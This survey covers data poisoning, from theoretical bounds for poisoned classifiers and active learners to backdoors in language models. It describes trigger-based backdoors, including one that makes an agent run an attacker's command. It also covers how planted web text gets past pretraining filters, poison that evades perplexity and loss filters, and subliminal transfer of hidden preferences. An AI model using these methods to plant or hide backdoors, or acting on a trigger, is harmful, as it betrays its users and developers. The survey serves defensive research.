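Some systems cannot abstain because they must classify every message. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) worked out how often such a learner must err if the attacker knows which message it will face. When some rule in the class is perfect, the best achievable error is of the order dη, where d measures the complexity of the class and η is the fraction of the data the attacker can corrupt. The upper and lower bounds on the exact constant are far apart. The error grows with d because the attacker can concentrate the corruption. If a task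 consists of d equally common but unrelated parts, an attacker who can corrupt 1% of the data can corrupt about d% of the part that contains the target.

The learner splits m training examples into about 7ηm groups, where η is the fraction an attacker can corrupt. It trains a separate model on each group and takes a majority vote. With 1,000 messages and an attacker who can corrupt 1% of them, this gives 70 models trained on about 14 messages each, and the attacker can influence at most ten of the models. If the vote on a new message is 50 to 20, changing 14 training messages cannot reverse it.

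This vote shows that the prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. For example, a filter that labels everything spam is perfectly stable. The method that keeps all the plausible rules certifies that its label is correct, but it must assume that the true rule is in the class.

The attacker's task is easier when even the best rule makes mistakes. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must predict one more, while the attacker knows the answer and can change 1% of the tosses. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can almost always turn the majority against the right answer, and a learner that predicts the majority outcome will be wrong about 98% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, in such cases, an attacker can force any learner that doesn't use randomness to make at least about twice as many errors as the best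 rule.

Randomness helps because the learner can raise its chance of predicting heads gradually as the share of heads grows, so changing a few tosses changes that chance only slightly. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the lowest error a randomised learner can achieve exceeds the best rule's by about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 1 and 1% of the data is corrupted, √(dη) is 10%, whereas dη is 1%. The learner can do equally well even if the attacker sees its random choices before corrupting the data.

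### When early corruption misleads the learner

Both the plausible-rule method and the vote need a budget set in advance. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) studies a learner that does not know how much corruption to expect. Messages arrive one at a time, and the learner immediately decides whether to request each label. In the total corruption, C, flipping one label with certainty counts as 1, and changing the chance of a label by 10 percentage points counts as 0.1.

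A passive learner, which receives every label, recovers if the attacker stops. Suppose ten of the first 100 messages score between 0.50 and 0.60, and the attacker labels all ten good when they are spam. After 10,000 messages, about 1,000 will have scored in that range, so the ten false labels will hardly matter. But an active learner that discarded every threshold below 0.60 because of the early labels would never query that range again, so it would keep mislabelling 10% of all mail even if every later label were correct.

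RobustCAL, a standard active learner, is more careful. It discards a rule only if the rule has made more mistakes than the best one by a margin larger than chance would explain. The margin shrinks as labels accumulate, so a small but persistent bias can still defeat it. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example that can be put in terms of email. Suppose 64% of messages are newsletters that half of users consider spam, 1% are a rare scam and 35% are ordinary spam. The learner is choosing between two filters:

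| Filter | True error | Error while the attacker is active |
|---|---|---|
| Labels everything spam | 32% | 34% |
| Labels newsletters and the scam good | 33% | 31% |

The attacker only has to lower the share of newsletters reported as spam from 50% to about 47%. After enough messages, RobustCAL discards the better filter. It makes queries only when the remaining filters disagree, so with just one left it stops querying and keeps letting the scam through.

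One remedy is to widen the margin by half the share of messages on which the two rules differ. The filters in the table differ on 65% of messages, so the margin would be at least 32.5 percentage points and the learner would keep both filters. This works if the corruption does not exceed an eighth of the messages at any of the learner's checkpoints. An attacker can break that condition by corrupting nearly all the early labels and then stopping.

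Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, CALruption, never discards a rule permanently. It works in rounds, each about four times as long as the last. At the end of a round, it estimates how much worse each rule is than the best one, then sets the chance of querying each message. The chance is high if any two rules that both seem good disagree about the message, and low but not zero if every disagreement involves a rule that seems poor. To correct for this uneven selection, the algorithm gives a label that had a 1% chance of being requested a weight of 100. Such large weights could make an ordinary average erratic, so it uses one that limits the effect of extreme values.

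This soft elimination lets the learner recover when early corruption makes a good rule look bad. The learner still requests a few labels that can reveal the mistake, and the longer rounds that follow outweigh the corrupted one. The method needs about C extra labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The table compares the methods, with R* as the error of the best rule. It treats θ as a constant for the first three methods. It leaves out other constants and most logarithmic factors throughout.

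| Method | Labels | Effect of corruption | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | m | Extra error of R*C/m | Alters labels by a plan fixed in advance |
| RobustCAL with wider margin | R*m + log m | Extra error of R*C/m | The same, with at most an eighth corrupted at each checkpoint |
| CALruption | R*²m + log m + C | Extra error of up to C/m | Alters labels by a plan fixed in advance |
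| Keeping all plausible rules | θηm + θd | Abstention | Alters messages and labels, and can predict the queries |

For a million messages with 1,000 false labels, where the best rule has 1% error, passive learning uses all million labels, RobustCAL about 10,000 and CALruption about 1,100. Corruption could add up to 0.1 percentage points to CALruption's error, compared with 0.001 percentage points for the other two.

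These figures are useful only for comparing the methods, because the constants are very large. The theorem for CALruption requires more than a billion messages, though fewer labels, to get within 10 percentage points of the best of 1,001 thresholds with 95% confidence. The algorithm also compares every pair of rules, which is impractical for most rule classes. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could withstand an attacker who adapts to the learner's queries.

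### Do the assumptions hold for neural networks?

The guarantee for confident predictions requires a known class of rules that contains the true one, a limit on the corruption, and a way to determine where the plausible rules disagree. All three requirements are hard to meet with neural networks. The guarantee also covers only corrupted training data, so it doesn't protect against a spammer who manipulates a message after training.

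The most basic problem is that a hypothesis class of large networks can usually fit the training data perfectly while giving a new message either label. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that the learner must then abstain. If it abstains on every new message, the guarantee is correct but useless.

They propose ranking rules by complexity, so that the learner can ignore implausible ones. In the threshold example, suppose the class contains every possible labelling of the scores from 0 to 1, and complexity is the number of times the label switches. The simplest rule that fits the data switches once, near 0.51, and labels a message at 0.30 good. A rule that switches to spam just before 0.30 and back just after it would label that message spam, but it needs three switches in all. Any rule that labels the message spam with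 fewer switches makes more than ten mistakes on the data. The learner can therefore guarantee that the message is good if the true rule has fewer than three switches and the attacker changed at most ten labels.

Someone still has to decide how complex the true rule could be. Counting switches is easy on a line, but no measure is as obvious for a network that classifies email. Blum and Saless also consider the distance from a message to the rule's boundary. They regard a rule as less natural if its boundary is very close to a message surrounded by others of the same kind.

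The budget is also hard to know. If the operator allows for five false labels in the threshold example and the attacker flips ten, the learner keeps only thresholds from 0.505 to 0.515. This range excludes the true threshold, so the learner confidently labels spam between 0.50 and 0.505 as good. A generous budget avoids such errors but requires more labels. As calculated earlier, 1,000 random checks that find no corruption still allow nearly 3,000 corrupted examples in a million, assuming the checks are correct. With a θ of 2, allowing for 3,000 would take roughly 35,000 labels, ignoring the unknown constant.

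Honest mistakes count against the budget too, and people sorting email get about 3% to 7% of labels wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* allows each rule more mistakes so that its method also works on data that no rule fits perfectly. A confident prediction about a message can then be wrong only if every rule with a low error on the clean data is also wrong about that message.

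To find the disagreements, the learner can train twice for each new message, once with the message forced to be spam and once with it forced to be good, and compare the mistakes. In the threshold example, a rule can label a message at 0.56 as spam without making any mistakes, but a rule that labels it good must make at least 51. The spam label is therefore correct unless the attacker changed more than 50 examples. Training twice per message takes little computation for a threshold but a lot for a large network. The guarantee also holds only if each run finds the rule with the fewest mistakes, which network training does not ensure.

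Faster methods exist for special cases. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers on certain well-behaved distributions, and Blum and Saless avoid full retraining for some simple classes. For neural networks, *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (2022) describes disagreement-based learning as impractical. An operator could train a small committee of networks and check whether they disagree, but their agreement would guarantee nothing, because another network might fit the data just as well and disagree with them.

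Active learning may not save enough labels to justify the effort. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that it improved results by only 1% to 4% over random selection when labels were scarce. Training on altered copies of the data and using unlabelled examples improved results by up to 60%, even with random selection. An operator worried about poisoning may therefore lose little by choosing examples at random, although unlabelled data can also be poisoned, as Carlini demonstrated.

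### Later theory

More recent work needs fewer labels or less computation, but makes different assumptions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents the first computationally efficient active learner that can abstain. However noisy the labels are, the number it needs grows only as a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the target error. It treats abstention as slightly better than a random guess, and it abstains only on examples whose true label is close to a coin flip. Such abstention would not be enough against the attacker in the threshold example, where the learner has to abstain on messages whose true labels are certain.

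*Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find fake accounts in a network. The attacker can create as many fake accounts as there are genuine ones and link them to each other in any pattern, but can connect them to at most b genuine accounts. The fake accounts could form an exact copy of the genuine network, so no algorithm can tell from the structure alone which half is real. If the fakes make up a substantial share of the network, the paper's algorithm finds them with an error of ε times their number, using about b/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

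As with the threshold learner, the number of queries grows in proportion to the attacker's budget. The method also needs a well-connected genuine network, in which every large group of genuine accounts has many neighbours outside the group. The budget b must be much smaller than the fewest outside neighbours that any such group has. For the algorithm to misclassify at most 10% of all accounts, the theorem requires b to be less than about a millionth of that number, before constants and logarithmic factors. Bressan and colleagues also assume that every query gets a true answer, which an operator might obtain by watching how an account behaves.

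## What screening finds in language-model training data

The guarantees above all hold only if the attacker corrupts a limited share of the pool, but even a tiny share can be enough to compromise a language model. A developer first pretrains the model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in billions of words of text, mostly from the public web, then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of example conversations. An attacker can try to poison the pretraining data by publishing on the web, or the fine-tuning data by contributing conversations.

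### How many documents an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned pretraining documents it takes to create a simple backdoor (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

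To decide whether an attack had worked, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it))

where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a very high perplexity. An attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

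The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If documents in that training set averaged 1,000 tokens, about one in a million was poisoned, and a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 2.6 million clean ones.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

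A fixed count may not apply to every model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack, so an operator can't count on diluting a suspect dataset to make it safe. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 600 poisoned fine-tuning examples carried a persona linked to the name Michael. When the name was present, the models showed the persona at most 8.3% of the time with up to 1,000 clean examples added, but more than 70% of the time with 20,000 clean examples of the same kind. General instruction data did not have this effect.

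Producing gibberish is also unusually simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that normally follows pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, tested a more dangerous behaviour through both stages. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command whenever a request mentioned a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path.

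The researchers drew 32 responses to each test request and counted a success if any of them contained the command. By that measure, the attack on the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded on 92.7% of requests, while 50.9% of individual responses contained the command. The choice of measure matters even more for weaker attacks. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of requests, but only 1.8% of responses contained the command. If every request had been equally vulnerable, a 1.8% chance per response would have led to success on about 44% of requests. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in certain requests or training runs, and a developer who tested only a few requests could easily have missed the backdoor.

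A 0.1% share amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment. With only 2,500 documents, the rare-string attack still succeeded on 1.4% of requests, although this result comes from a single training run. The 250-document figure is therefore best read as the number needed for one simple behaviour.

The most effective poison stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent would have been much easier for a filter to recognise by their format, but they succeeded on only 3.2% of requests. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison to stop such an attack, though they did not test any filters.

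### From a web page to the training set

Text planted on the web reaches a model only if it gets through the developer's data processing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate how often this happens. Their measure, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(the page accepts the text) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(the filters keep it)

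They applied it to comments posted under web pages. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced these comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages, not on live sites. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Rules on length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages. A language test kept the 40.4% of those that were in English, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the English pages. Together, the filters kept 5.5% of the pages, so the chance of inclusion was 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%.

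At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments. Automated posting could handle this volume, but the comparison with the gibberish experiment is loose because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Some sites also have defences against automated posting that do not appear in a saved page.

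Some kinds of poison are lost before training begins. Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before training, and in the tests this removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Poison in automatically placed adverts never reached the training data, because such adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, and the crawler saves the page without running it.

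The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, but they were not detecting the poison, because they also removed 92.8% of the same pages with their original comments. They assess whole pages, so a planted comment can enter the training set if it appears below a good article. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page saved at different times. These methods all use evidence about where the text came from, which an attacker may find harder to fake than good prose.

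It is less clear how much of the poison's effect remains in the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.1% poison, their largest, 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often after pretraining, but only 2.6 points more often after clean fine-tuning. Smaller models kept more of the bias. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a backdoor, which worked on 13% of requests to their smallest model and 93% to their largest. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data affects a general preference but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to remove the backdoor.

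### When poison looks more ordinary than clean data

Perplexity can also serve as an anomaly score. Strange characters or misplaced words make a text harder to predict, so a filter can remove the texts with the highest perplexity. Similarly, a loss filter removes the examples whose answers the trained model predicts worst.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried both filters on fine-tuning data that plants a backdoor while raising a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. The higher score gives developers a reason to use the data. With 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked on at least 82% of inputs containing the trigger in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario.

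The results are easiest to read as AUROC, the measure used earlier for spectral signatures, which shows how often a poisoned example scores higher than a clean one. Suppose three clean messages have perplexities of 30, 60 and 90, and three poisoned messages have perplexities of 20, 25 and 40. The poisoned message scores higher in only one of the nine possible poisoned-clean pairs (40 against 30), so the AUROC is 1/9, or about 0.11. A filter that deleted the three messages with the highest perplexity would delete two clean messages and one poisoned one.

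An AUROC near 0.1 means that the score does separate the two groups, but in the wrong direction, because the poison looks more ordinary than the clean data. Wu and colleagues found this for both filters:

| Data | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Perplexity AUROC | Poison caught by perplexity | Loss AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% | 0.029 |
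| Tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% | 0.000 |

The detection rates were measured at a false-positive rate of up to 5%. Deleting 5% of the data at random would have caught about 5% of the poison. The perplexity filter caught less than that on all three tasks, so it did worse than chance.

The triggers help explain the low perplexities. For the tweets, the trigger was the subject of AI. The attacker chose real tweets about AI and changed only their labels, so the text contained nothing odd to detect. These tweets were probably easier to predict than the average tweet.

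The losses were low because the model had already trained on the poisoned data for two passes before the filter scored it. A rule such as "label every tweet about AI negative" is easier to learn than the real task, so the model soon predicted the poisoned labels better than the clean ones. The same problem appeared earlier with the small spam filter, where loss could no longer be used to find the poison once the attack had succeeded.

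### Would reversing the score help?

Deleting the examples with the lowest scores would raise the AUROC for perplexity on the tweets from 0.098 to 0.902, and the loss score would rank the poison almost perfectly on all three tasks. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

Reversing the perplexity score would probably not help for long against an attacker who adapts. The operator has to choose a direction without knowing the attack, and a trigger made of strange characters would still raise perplexity. The operator could delete examples at both extremes, but would then have to split the permitted false positives between them. The attacker's best response is to write poison of average perplexity. The poisoned multiple-choice questions, whose trigger was a change in how the answer options were labelled, were already close to average, and reversing the score would give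 an AUROC of only 0.586 on them.

Loss may be harder for an attacker to disguise. A backdoor works because the model has learned to give the attacker's answer, and low loss is a direct sign of that learning. The attacker could raise the loss by varying the wording of the poisoned answers, but this might weaken the backdoor. It might be easier to add harmless examples with very predictable answers, so that a reversed filter, which removes low-loss examples, deletes those first. The operator also has to train a model on the suspect data to obtain the scores, and the filter would remove many easy examples from clean datasets.

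### Detectors and judges that read the text

More elaborate detectors learn what normal text looks like from the dataset itself. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested three of them. The study's poison was meant to make the finished model reveal other people's contributions. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of exercises that an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4% with the poison.

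The researchers ran each detector on the instructions, on the responses, and on both together. Five of the nine combinations found no poison. The best combination, the CVDD detector applied to the responses, found 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

A detector called DATE, applied to the instructions, found 40% of the poison, but only 2% of its flags were correct. It flagged about 100 texts, so about two flags were correct. Those two made up 40% of the poison, so there were only about five poisoned texts to find. The researchers had removed duplicates before running the detectors, so the 100 poisoned examples seem to have shared about five instructions. Counting repeated instructions might have exposed them.

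The study also used a language model to judge each example on relevance, safety, respect for privacy and other criteria. The model flagged 4.1% of the poisoned examples. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly less than the 1.9% expected from flagging at random. The poisoned examples were well-written exercises, which a quality check isn't designed to catch.

### Ranking by influence, then checking the content

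A content check can do much better when the defender knows what kind of harm to look for. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, built such a defence for models that summarise documents. The attacks they considered reversed a document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a bias against some social group. The defence has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data, estimate how much each example influences its loss on 1,000 clean documents, and keep the 20% with the greatest influence.
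2. Check those examples for each kind of harm. One classifier compares the sentiment of the summary with that of the document, another looks for unsafe language, a third tests whether the document supports the summary, and a count of negative descriptions compares social groups.
3. Adjust the model to make it worse at reproducing the flagged summaries, stopping if its ordinary summaries deteriorate.

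The top 20% by influence contained 87% to 89% of the poisoned examples. Keeping only the top 10% reduced this to between 71% and 73%, while keeping the top 50% tripled the false positives. If 500 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the top 20% would be 2,000 examples, about 440 of them poisoned, so nearly four in five would be clean. The final precision of 85% to 92% must therefore come mostly from the content checks.

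This approach suits attacks that affect most of a model's output. As explained earlier, influence on clean documents doesn't reliably reveal a targeted attack or a backdoor, but poison that makes summaries generally negative should affect the summaries of clean documents. Poison made up at least 2.5% of the fine-tuning data in these experiments, far more than in the gibberish attack.

The defence stopped the poisoned behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average. Thota and Nilizadeh then tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to evade it by choosing less influential examples, mixing several kinds of harm, disguising the training signal or spreading the poison out. Its success rate fell only to between 78% and 82%. However, these attacks still aimed at harms that the defence could check for. The poisoned mathematics exercises would have passed all four content checks, however influential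 they were.

### Looking for shared patterns

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to filter image-text training pairs without specifying in advance what harm to look for. They reason that a small set of poisoned pairs can change a model only if the pairs push it in the same direction, so the pairs should have something in common even if each looks normal by itself.

TraceGuard computes six measures of such patterns. One is the average similarity between an example's caption and the captions of the ten images most similar to the example's image. Another is how common the example's phrases are in the whole collection. A third deletes a phrase from the caption and checks whether the caption then fits its neighbours better. If the average similarity rises from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, the attacker may have added that phrase. The similarities come from public models, so the defender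 does not have to train on the suspect data first.

The filter combines these measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the most suspicious tenth. It then orders the examples by suspicion and chooses the share p to remove that maximises

p × (c − 2)

where c is the average count among the removed examples minus the average count among the rest. Suppose c is 4.2 for the top 5% of examples, 3.4 for the top 10% and 2.1 for the top 20%. The results are 0.11, 0.14 and 0.02, so the filter selects the top 10%. If many of the selected examples share a phrase that is uncommon elsewhere, the filter can instead remove every example containing that phrase.

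Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23% of the clean data. In 13 cases, the attack's success measure was 1% or less after training on the filtered data.

Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test, removing only the poison the filter detected left the success rate at 79%, while also removing the few examples it missed reduced the rate to 1.6%.

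Li and colleagues also gave attackers full knowledge of the TraceGuard filter. One attacker changed both images and wording, and TraceGuard found only 1% of the poison, but these changes also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. This supports the idea that poison needs a shared pattern. Another attacker evaded the filter with less damage to the attack by alternating between two wordings. TraceGuard then found 13% of the poison instead of all of it, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

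In tests that varied the amount of poison from one attack, TraceGuard also missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. It removed 5% to 10% of the data in collections that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean collection assembled from several sources. It removes clean data partly because it always selects something. If no share of the data stands out clearly, the filter falls back on the smallest share it considers. An operator therefore cannot treat its selections as evidence of an attack.

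TraceGuard has not been shown to work on text alone. Its method of counting repeated phrases would be easy to apply there, but most of its measures depend on comparing images with captions.

### Auditing the dataset and the model together

A developer who sells fine-tuning as a service can examine both the customer's data and the resulting model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this task to a language-model agent. The agent can read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of harmful requests and write code. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

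The agent is active in both senses described earlier, because it chooses which examples to read and then tests the model. In one attack, the customer's data trained the model to answer harmful questions in a cipher. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher and put an encoded harmful question to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. Neither a content filter on the data nor an ordinary safety test of the model would have revealed the attack.

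Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, auditing each 20 times. They chose attacks in which the individual examples passed content moderation. The table shows the share of audits of malicious jobs that the agent scored above the cutoff, for two permitted false-positive rates:

| Tools | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
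|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Reading the data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Adapting the benchmark to the suspected attack made a large difference. The agent adds the suspected trigger to each harmful request, or encodes the request in the cipher it has found. It reads the data to decide what to try, then uses the model's answers to check whether its suspicion was right.

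The false-positive rates are uncertain because they come from only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless jobs, so a rate of 1% means a single false alarm. With all the tools, allowing that one alarm raised the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. The adapted benchmark without the extra tools might therefore suit an operator who wants very few false alarms better. A different selection of harmless jobs could also change the results considerably, especially since harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's safety training by accident. The agent may then correctly judge the model unsafe but wrongly conclude that the customer is malicious.

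Egler and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also write training examples to distract the agent rather than to teach the model. The audit is practical for a fine-tuning dataset, which an agent can summarise in full. A pretraining set of 260 billion tokens is far too large for that, so its developer has to rely on scores that take less compute to choose what an agent or a person will read.

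## Corruption that no single example shows

Choosing which examples a person or an agent reads helps only if the reader can recognise corruption on seeing it. The defences described so far mostly assume this. Even the ten flipped labels in the threshold example, which no algorithm could identify from the data, were each wrong, and a trusted source could have corrected them. But a dataset can also change a model through a pattern spread across thousands of examples that are each correct and harmless, and an honest checker would approve them all.

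### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect of this kind, called subliminal learning, which can occur when one language model (the student) trains on text written by another (the teacher). *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to owls. A student trained on the numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers with broadly misaligned behaviour also passed on that behaviour through numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack can also transfer, although the effect depends on the precise set-up.

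A theorem by Cloud and colleagues partly explains this. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), if the student and teacher models started from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the text is about.

A simplified version shows why. Let t be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher, and let g be the gradient of the model's output on some prompt. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · t. To close that gap, training moves the student's parameters in proportion to

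(g · t) g

The overlap between this step and t is (g · t)², which is never negative.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the second controls its preference for owls but also slightly affects how it continues a list of numbers. The teacher's second parameter is raised by 1, so t is (0, 1). If g is (2, 0.5) on a number prompt, the student's parameters change in proportion to (1, 0.25), and its preference for owls increases. In an unrelated model, the second parameter might affect numbers the opposite way, so that g is (2, −0.5). Closing the same gap would change that model's parameters in proportion to (1, −0.25), and its preference for owls would decrease.

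The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues gave a teacher model a favourite animal, had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects, and kept only the paraphrases that a language model judged faithful. Students trained on these chose dolphins 19 points more often, and eagles 11 points more often, than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. The preference for dolphins rose by 18 points even when the sentences attacked dolphins. A second language model rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, but no person checked them systematically.

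A hidden pattern can also come from poisoned pretraining data, without a biased teacher. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) poisoned less than 0.005% of the pretraining tokens and so taught models secret responses to secret prompts that never appeared in the data. They present the method as a way for dataset owners to prove that somebody trained on their data.

### Phantom Transfer

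In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a data-poisoning attack that works across model families. Subliminal learning would be a limited threat if it worked only between closely related models, and they note that Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer when a Qwen model trained on text from GPT-4o. The poisoned data in their own attack consists of short answers to ordinary requests, written by a teacher model that favours Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer in which a keyword list or a language model found a trace of the target, which left answers such as "A software intermediary" as an explanation of an API.

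The four students trained on this data were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Each then answered 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, country or religion. With data from a Gemma teacher, the students named the target in 51% of answers on average, compared with less than 1% after training on clean data. With data from a GPT-4.1 teacher, the average was 37%. Individual results ranged from 92% for Reagan in Gemma 3 to 2% for Stalin in OLMo 2, both with data from the Gemma teacher.

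Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences that act on the data. They ran six of them on all four students and all four targets, using the Gemma teacher's data:

| Defence | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Removing 10% of examples at random | 56% |
| Removing examples with unusually frequent words | 52% |
| The same, compared with a clean version of the dataset | 53% |
| Language-model judge looking for any poison | 53% |
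| Judge told the target and how the attack works | 48% |
| Another model paraphrasing every answer | 36% |

Random removal is a control and should make little difference, so the gap between 51% and 56% gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. By that standard, only paraphrasing clearly helped, and it was unreliable. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it reduced mentions of Reagan from 76% to 24%, but mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 46% to 52%.

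The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Even the uninformed filters found all the poison in a conventional backdoor attack that inserted an odd word, so weak filters alone don't explain the low rate. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) likewise showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

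Draganov and colleagues tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for examples that differ from the rest. The attack still succeeded in 30% to 82% of answers. But the biased teacher had written every example in these datasets, so there were no clean examples for the poisoned ones to differ from. The result is weak evidence of how these methods would perform if only a small share of the data were poisoned.

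The last defence was a classifier trained on known poisoned data for the same four targets. It identified which of five sources, four poisoned and one clean, an example came from 40% of the time, twice the rate of random guessing. The researchers discarded everything it did not classify as clean. This stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three still succeeded in 34% to 56% of answers.

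### Why other experiments found the effect fragile

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that small changes often prevent a student model from acquiring its teacher's preference. Paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed the effect, as did mixing data from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher, even though both had the same preference. The researchers also identified the points in the training text where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. These "divergence tokens" made up about 5% to 18% of the text. Students trained only on them still acquired the teacher's preference, while students trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it.

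Each study paraphrased differently, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Phantom Transfer. Schrodi and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, while Draganov and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases, so they carried its preference instead of removing it.

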